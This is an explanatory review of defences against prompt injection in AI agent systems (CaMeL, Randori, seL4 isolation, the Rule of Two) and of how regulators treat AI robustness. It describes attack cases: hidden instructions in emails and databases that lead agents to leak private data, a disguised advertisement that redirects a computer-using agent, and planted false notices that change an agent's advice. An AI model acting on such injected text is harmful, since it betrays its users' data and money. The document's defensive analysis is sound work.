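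Alhindi built a system of AI agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads email, another approves payments, and another makes them. If a supplier's email contains an instruction to pay, the agent that reads it cannot make payments. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits whatever the models output. Alhindi used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code with a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification.

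Alhindi tested the approach on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The limits cut the success rate of prompt injections from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks. The kernel blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code.

Permissions limit which functions an agent can use, but it can still misuse the ones it has. Alhindi's approval agent, for example, could approve a false invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how an agent with permission to send email could leak private data in a message that looks ordinary.

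### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls how an agent uses its permissions for each request. It fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, then tracks where data may go. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
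2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the email, the address counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the user has not marked the address as trusted, the interpreter can ask for approval.

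Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The plan has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one. As in a parameterised query, untrusted text can supply values for the plan but can't change its structure.

The hidden text could still trick the quarantined model into giving the stranger's address as Bob's. The policy check is meant to catch this. Willison's earlier two-model design, proposed in 2023, had no such check.

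### CaMeL's results and costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands note in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment. In the other, the agent only quoted a malicious hotel review, which the benchmark's scoring counted as a successful attack.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues found a much greater loss of task performance when they reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks. They ran each of 16 ordinary tasks three times, with and without the policy checks. The table also includes Randori, their own agent. The number of attacks varies because some attacked runs of CaMeL did not finish.

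| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Same | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Same | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Same | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Most of the protection seems to come from fixing the plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for that task. The policy checks stopped the few attacks that remained, but they also blocked many legitimate requests. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a file wants the payee's details to come from that file, but a strict policy blocks payments whose recipient comes from untrusted data.

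The size of this loss is uncertain because the test had only 16 tasks, but other tests also suggest a loss. Garby and colleagues cite a study in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies on. In *AutoDojo*'s comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

Fixing the plan in advance can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete and add setup work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks on 112 professional tasks performed by teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output beforehand, because the privileged model writes code to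 process results it never sees.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak a secret when a program skips a step. Suppose a plan starts by labeling a customer as rich and changes the label only if the balance is low. CaMeL tags the label as secret only when it changes, so if the balance is high, the label stays public even though it now reveals something about the balance.

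CaMeL's retries can also leak secrets. When a plan fails, software outside the tracking system tries again. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

Randori has proofs that rule out leaks of the first kind, and it runs its plan in a simulation first so that it needs no retries in the real world. It completes more tasks because the plan can approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) instead adds checks of a plan before it runs.

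**False information.** An attacker may be able to change an agent's decision without adding an instruction, by falsifying the data the agent reads to make it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. Both successful attacks on Randori were close to this. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking the data cannot solve this problem if the user wants the file to determine the payment.

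Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' example, every agent runs CaMeL. A coordinating agent gets a summary of job applications from a database and asks another agent to send it to Julie. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator's plan is safe, but the coordinator pastes the summary into its message to the other agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request and emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

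The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps all tool output out of instructions. Their benchmark ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks were against two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test does not show how much CaMeL would help the strongest models against harder attacks.

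An agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen is harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 109 of the tasks without protection. With this design, it completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

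An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that developers can apply before they build anything. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

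- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three, a human or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule targets attacks in which a stranger's text reaches an agent, the agent finds private data, and the agent sends that data out. Removing any one of the properties breaks the chain. Meta gives these examples:

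| Agent | What it can do | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Research assistant | Read the web, fill in forms and send requests anywhere | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins |
| Internal programming agent | Use and change a company's working systems | Software filters out material by untrusted authors |

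The rule gives less protection when the harm comes from advice. An agent that summarises patients' records for a doctor reads text that other people wrote and has access to private data, but it can't act, so it satisfies the rule. A false note could still lead it to recommend a dangerous drug. Meta says the rule does not cover "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer, but misinformation may be the most serious result in a hospital.

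A team of agents can also break the rule even when each agent obeys it. In Alhindi's accounts office, text from a supplier's email can pass through several agents and influence one that handles money. Because the connections between these agents are fixed, Alhindi could search for dangerous combinations before running the system.

### Approval, rate limits and manual operation

Human approval can stop an irreversible action, such as a payment or deletion, if the person recognises that something is wrong. It helps much less when the action looks routine, as the experiments with physicians and security analysts showed. People who constantly receive requests may also start to approve everything. It is better to ask rarely and to show the approver information from outside the agent, such as the supplier's bank details from a signed contract.

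A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. If an agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day and the firm would notice a fraud within three days, an attacker can steal at most about $6,000. The limit doesn't stop the first payment, and it doesn't help if a single action could be catastrophic. Rate limits can also protect agents from each other. Alhindi gives each agent its own allowance of processor time, so an agent that floods a shared tool with requests cannot stop the others from working.

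Switching to manual operation limits how long a failure lasts. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety engineering practice of defining the conditions a system can handle, detecting when it has left them, and switching to a safe fallback. A fooled model may remain confident, so the switch should not depend on the model's own judgment. Manual operation requires staff who still know how to do the work, and an attacker may try to trigger it just to disrupt the service.

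### Why two checks may fail together

Many systems add a second model or sensor to check the first. Suppose that of 1,000 attacks on an agent, 20 (2%) fool its model and 100 (10%) get past a separate check. If the failures are independent, the check misses 10% of the 20, so two attacks succeed, or 0.2%. But the 100 could include all 20 that fool the model, in which case 2% still succeed and the check doesn't help.

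The calculation is:

attacks that succeed = attacks that fool the model × share of those that the check also misses

If the check misses half of the attacks that fool the model, the success rate is 1%, five times the 0.2% estimated for independent failures. The rate could be below 0.2% if the check is especially good at catching attacks the model misses. Testing the model and the check separately can't distinguish these cases. Testers need to run the check on attacks that have fooled the model.

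Attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data, which is one reason to expect those models to fail together. Different models can also fail together because they read the same false evidence, as the teams of medical agents did when someone planted a note in a patient's record.

The problem can extend to whole industries. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, that many operators may depend on the same model, document collection or update service. One compromise could then affect all of them at once.

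Foerster and colleagues tested two checks against attacks on their screen-reading agent. The first compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code. It caught the fake cookie notice in a simple banner, because the code labelled the banner as an advertisement, but it failed on a type of banner whose label the attacker could change. The second used different models to verify the first model's reading of the screenshot. The attacker altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave a plausible answer, and that answer passed the check, even though the researchers had made the check so strict that it raised many false alarms.

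A second model, like a human reviewer, needs its own evidence. Using a different company's model helps less if both models read the same web page.

### An AI agent at a water utility

Thapa and colleagues describe an electricity operator whose AI assistant consults manuals, fault reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. The assistant then recommends an action that looks normal but is unsafe, and a busy operator accepts it.

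A water utility could face a similar attack. Suppose its agent advises on pumps and chlorine, and an attacker plants a false notice that the plant's chlorine sensors read too high. The agent then recommends a larger dose. Separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the notice contains no hidden instruction.

For high-risk or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the agent's authority is limited, observable and reversible. At the water utility, the agent could read documents and sensor data but would have no connection to the equipment. An engineer would review each proposal and enter any change. A separate controller without AI would reject doses outside a safe range and changes that are too fast. If the agent seemed unreliable, staff could disconnect it and run the plant themselves.

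An engineer who reads the false notice might approve the larger dose. The controller would still keep the dose within the safe range, as long as the agent cannot change the controller's settings. A reading from another chlorine sensor might not convince staff, because the notice has given them a reason to distrust the sensors. A water sample tested by hand would be better evidence.

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether such a system is ready for use. The table applies them to the water utility.

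| Criterion | What the utility would need to show |
|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Staff can make the plant safe quickly enough after the agent starts to give unsafe advice |
| Explainability and interpretability | The engineer can see which documents and readings led to a proposal, how uncertain it is, and what else to do |
| Adversarial robustness | The plant stays safe under combined attacks, such as a false notice and a tampered sensor |
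| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Staff know which models, documents and update services the agent uses, and can quickly restore earlier versions |
| Incident response | Staff can isolate the agent, preserve evidence, work with the supplier and keep the water running |

The first criterion includes the time people need to respond. Suppose an alarm sounds after two minutes, and staff take 15 minutes to confirm it and three more to correct the dose. A detector twice as fast would cut the total from 20 minutes to 19. A clear rule about who may override the agent might save much more.

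Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth criterion is limited, because knowing where a model came from does not prove that it behaves safely. They derived all five criteria from a review of 226 sources, not from trials at working utilities, and found relatively little evidence on how AI failures spread between infrastructure systems. The criteria give operators useful questions to ask, but meeting them would not guarantee safety.

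### Do the restrictions make agents useless?

People use agents to avoid doing every step themselves, so an agent that refuses half its tasks or keeps asking for approval may save them little work. CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks, which makes this a serious objection.

Other designs reduce task completion much less. Randori with its protections on completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, two defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Stronger models may also reduce the loss, as they did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

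Some of the tasks that restrictions prevent are also the most dangerous to delegate. *AutoDojo* separates tasks by how much the user leaves open. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open, a request to pay the bill in a file leaves the amount and payee open, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the action open. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Preventing an agent from following instructions on a web page makes it less convenient, but it also stops anyone who can edit the page from directing the agent.

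The objection is weak for the water utility, because the agent can save engineers hours of reading without controlling a pump. It is stronger for a personal assistant that is useful mainly because it acts without asking. A low spending limit may be a better compromise there than a strict policy. The objection is also strong when waiting for approval would be dangerous, such as when an intruder enters a network at night. The operator could then let the agent take easily reversed actions, such as disconnecting one office computer, and require approval for the rest.

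## What do laws and standards require?

Few laws deal directly with attacks on AI. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of the AI systems the Act allows on the market, it sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" ones, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

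The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the main rule on attacks. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must also be resilient when unauthorised outsiders try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures against:

- data poisoning
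- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data from a model
- flaws in the model.

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes research on both adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. Article 15 of the Act covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. If a hospital is told that a product meets the Act's robustness requirement, it has therefore learned little about how the product handles attacks.

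The list does not mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to include it. The duty applies less clearly to people who misuse ordinary access. For example, a borrower is authorised to fill in a loan application but not to use it to manipulate the lender's model. A court would probably see that as an attack, though the phrase "unauthorised third parties" is ambiguous.

Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and validated. Neither requirement prescribes a test or a pass mark.

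Article 55 is more explicit about testing, but it covers only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A model could do well in these tests and still follow an instruction hidden in a hospital's email.

### Which critical uses are high-risk?

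High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. But Article 15 does not apply to several of the systems discussed earlier.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Model that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Diagnostic model in a medical device that needs outside approval | Yes |
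| AI that keeps a water supply safe | Yes |
| Bank's fraud screen | No, because the credit category exempts fraud detection |
| Malware detector | Usually not, because the Act's preamble excludes tools used only for cybersecurity |
| Driverless car | Not directly, because vehicle law governs it |
| Maven | No, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

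An agent that only advises a water utility's engineers is harder to classify. The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, excludes AI used solely for user assistance from the definition of a safety component. The exclusion doesn't apply if the AI's failure would endanger health or safety, and bad advice about chlorine could do that.

The Act therefore leaves out many guards, even though they face the most attacks. It does so because it is meant to protect people affected by AI, and a weak fraud screen mainly costs the bank money. Other laws fill part of the gap. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some larger financial firms to have testers imitate real attackers against live systems at least every three years. These tests could include the fraud screen, though the law does not specifically require it.

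### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, also adds machinery to the products, including cars and aircraft, to which Article 15 applies only through their own safety laws.

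Regulators must treat a high-risk AI system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital components. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. This may save paperwork, but the manufacturer still has to work out what level is appropriate.

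The Omnibus also changes who enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside experts and order the company to give it access to a system. National authorities keep responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure and regulated products, and for systems that police forces and financial institutions provide.

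### What counts as "appropriate"?

The EU usually writes broad requirements into law and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission has asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that any system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then have the burden of proving otherwise.

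The European Commission first requested standards in May 2023. In June 2025, it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. In the new request, the Commission asked for standards that cover everything in Article 15's paragraphs on robustness and cybersecurity, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

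CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025, they agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. When they skip the vote, they can address comments from the consultation only in the standard's next version, so a weakness that a security expert points out could remain in the first one.

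The table shows the progress of the three most relevant standards.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, with legal effect since 14 October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including attacks on AI | Draft released in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

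The quality management standard EN 18286 concerns how a company is run. Following it may help a company keep track of its tests and repairs, but it does not show that a model can withstand attack, even though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert records the date the standard gained legal effect.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is closer to what a hospital or water utility needs. It covers each attack named in Article 15, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a section on generative AI. Its testing clauses cover adversarial attacks, what the attacker is assumed to know, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and acceptance criteria.

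The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure, as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because no known technique makes a large language model fully robust, but a weak provider could use it as an excuse for doing less. Whether that happens will depend largely on how closely assessors examine the justification.

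CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the planned publication date, after which the Commission must still review the standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, gives the start date for the robustness standard. Work on that standard began almost a year after the Commission's deadline, leaving much less time before the rules apply.

### United States

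The United States has no general law like Article 15. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the source of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI described earlier, is voluntary. But a customer can require it in a contract, and an AI law that Texas passed in 2025 gives companies a possible defence against penalties if they follow a recognised risk framework such as NIST's.

NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is also voluntary. In it, Vassilev and colleagues warn that defenders have few theoretical guarantees to rely on, that stronger attacks later defeated many published defences, and that an organisation may have to trade robustness against accuracy or fairness. They therefore advise organisations to manage the remaining risk by other means, which is the approach CaMeL and the Rule of Two take.

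NIST has since begun to make this advice more specific. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. American federal agencies already have to choose controls from that catalogue, so the overlays may affect them more than the rest of NIST's AI guidance does.

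A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no minimum level of robustness. Early access could still help, because government testers might find a weakness before attackers do.

In practice, companies may have less choice than "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether or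 how the government tests models for robustness.

### British and international guidance

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, developed it into an international standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and address threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

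The ETSI standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". It requires developers to test models and systems for security before releasing them, and operators to test a system before deploying it. It only recommends that both use independent testers with relevant skills, so a company that hires no outside testers can still claim to follow the standard. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory.

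EN 304 223 is not one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act. A provider that follows it may have useful evidence for regulators, but regulators do not have to presume that the provider's system meets Article 15.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand issued advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies ask operators to decide whether they need AI, keep a human responsible for safety, test AI before connecting it to equipment, and have a way to run the plant without it. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the network.

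The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. This is stricter than Article 15, which has no such rule for any type of model, but the advice is not binding. For the water utility, the advice suggests the same design as Thapa and colleagues' bounded deployment.

### Medical devices

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security rules for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, list the device's software components, and have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. The FDA can refuse to approve a device that does not meet these requirements.

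The law does not mention adversarial examples or set a maximum attack success rate. The FDA's guidance is more detailed and covers threat models and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a device. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning and model evasion. Manufacturers don't have to follow guidance, but those that don't may have to convince the FDA that their alternative is as good.

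The rule has a large gap because some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device. A general chatbot that a physician consults about a prescription may never undergo FDA review, even though the experiments described earlier show that false text can make such models recommend dangerous drugs.

### Military weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, comes closest to requiring adaptive testing. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which developers must test realistically to show that they work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing a weapon only against last year's decoys would probably not meet that requirement.

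The directive also requires safeguards against tampering and new tests after changes to a weapon's software. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive binds the Defense Department, but the department wrote it, can change it, and checks its own compliance. Secrecy limits what outsiders can verify. The directive was also written for weapons, and Maven only advises, so the testing requirement probably does not apply to Maven, even though an enemy has just as much reason to deceive it.

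### Comparing the rules

None of these laws, standards or guides sets a numerical threshold for robustness to attack. They differ more in whom they bind and who checks compliance.

| Instrument | Who must act | Testing by adaptive attackers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified, though the draft standard has clauses on adversarial testing and red-teaming | Often the provider itself, or an outside assessor for many regulated products, with regulators able to investigate |
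| NIST's framework and profiles | Nobody, unless another rule or a contract requires it | Not required | The organisation itself |
| June 2026 executive order | Formally, no company | Not required | The US government, if a developer gives it access |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators that adopt it | Security testing required, independent testers recommended | The organisation, a customer or a certifier |
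| Advice by CISA and its partners | Nobody | Not required | The operator |
| US medical device law, section 524B | Manufacturers of connected devices | Not specified, though guidance recommends penetration testing | The FDA, before sale |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Required in substance | The department's own officials |

The rule that most clearly requires adaptive testing has the least independent checking. The FDA checks medical devices before sale, but the law it enforces contains little about AI. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the right attacks, and violations can bring large fines, but providers can assess their own compliance for most stand-alone uses.

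### Should regulators set numerical thresholds?

A regulator could require, for example, that attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios in a standard test. The main argument for such a limit is that "appropriate" otherwise means whatever the provider can justify. A company selling a product has a reason to choose an easy test and call the result adequate. With a numerical limit, a hospital could compare products, and a regulator could reject one without having to argue about what the law means.

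Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider chooses both, but they must suit the system's purpose. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether someone else should choose the thresholds.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds, or ways to measure robustness, for every system. A miss rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts job applications could be disastrous in one that sets drug doses. The paper recommends that standards instead set out how providers should choose suitable measures and prove that they work. For security, it favours goals for the whole system, because defences inside a model cannot be expected to work perfectly. Under a rule that covered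 only the model, a controller that blocks unsafe doses would not count towards the water utility's compliance.

An attack success rate also depends heavily on the test, as the study by Nasr and colleagues showed. If the law set a 1% limit without specifying the attacker, a provider could pass by testing against a weak one. If it specified a fixed set of attacks, developers could train against them.

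Aviation shows why limits on failure rates work better for accidents than for attacks. Aviation regulators aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often parts such as pumps and sensors break and combine the figures. But an attacker who finds a method that works can use it on every flight, so past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of attack.

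Checking that a system meets a limit can also take a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule described earlier, a limit of 1% takes about 300 independent scenarios with no successful attack. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, chance of passing. A longer test that allowed a few successful attacks would reject fewer systems that meet the limit, but it would require more scenarios.

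These objections are strong against a single number for all AI, but weaker against a number for a specific job. A medical regulator could set a limit for agents that handle prescriptions and specify how much access the attacker gets, how many attempts are allowed and how independent the testers must be. It could then update the attacks each year without changing the limit. The provider would still have to run the tests that a credible claim of robustness needs, but would no longer decide alone what counts as passing.

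### Cost and delay

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, officially because providers did not have the standards they needed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems.

Standards are voluntary, so a provider could in principle comply with the law without following them. It would then have to interpret "appropriate" itself, perhaps with help from lawyers and consultants. A regulator might later disagree with that interpretation, which is a greater risk for a small company than for a large one.

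Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until the robustness standard exists, the manufacturer may have to pay an outside assessor.

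The standards can also cost money. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of how standards will help to implement the Act, discusses these costs and a March 2024 case in which the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

The Omnibus gives small companies simpler forms and lets them scale their quality management to their size, but they must provide the same level of protection. This is right with respect to attacks, because a supplier's small size does not deter a thief from attacking a lender's credit model.

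The new dates may still leave too little time. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected by April 2027, only eight months before the rules apply to stand-alone systems. The Commission is preparing interim guidelines in case the standards are late again, and some governments have called for a freeze on parts of the Act.

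Some effects of delay last beyond the new dates, which strengthens the case against delaying further. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A credit model first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, while an identical one first sold a month later would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank's system has no such deadline.
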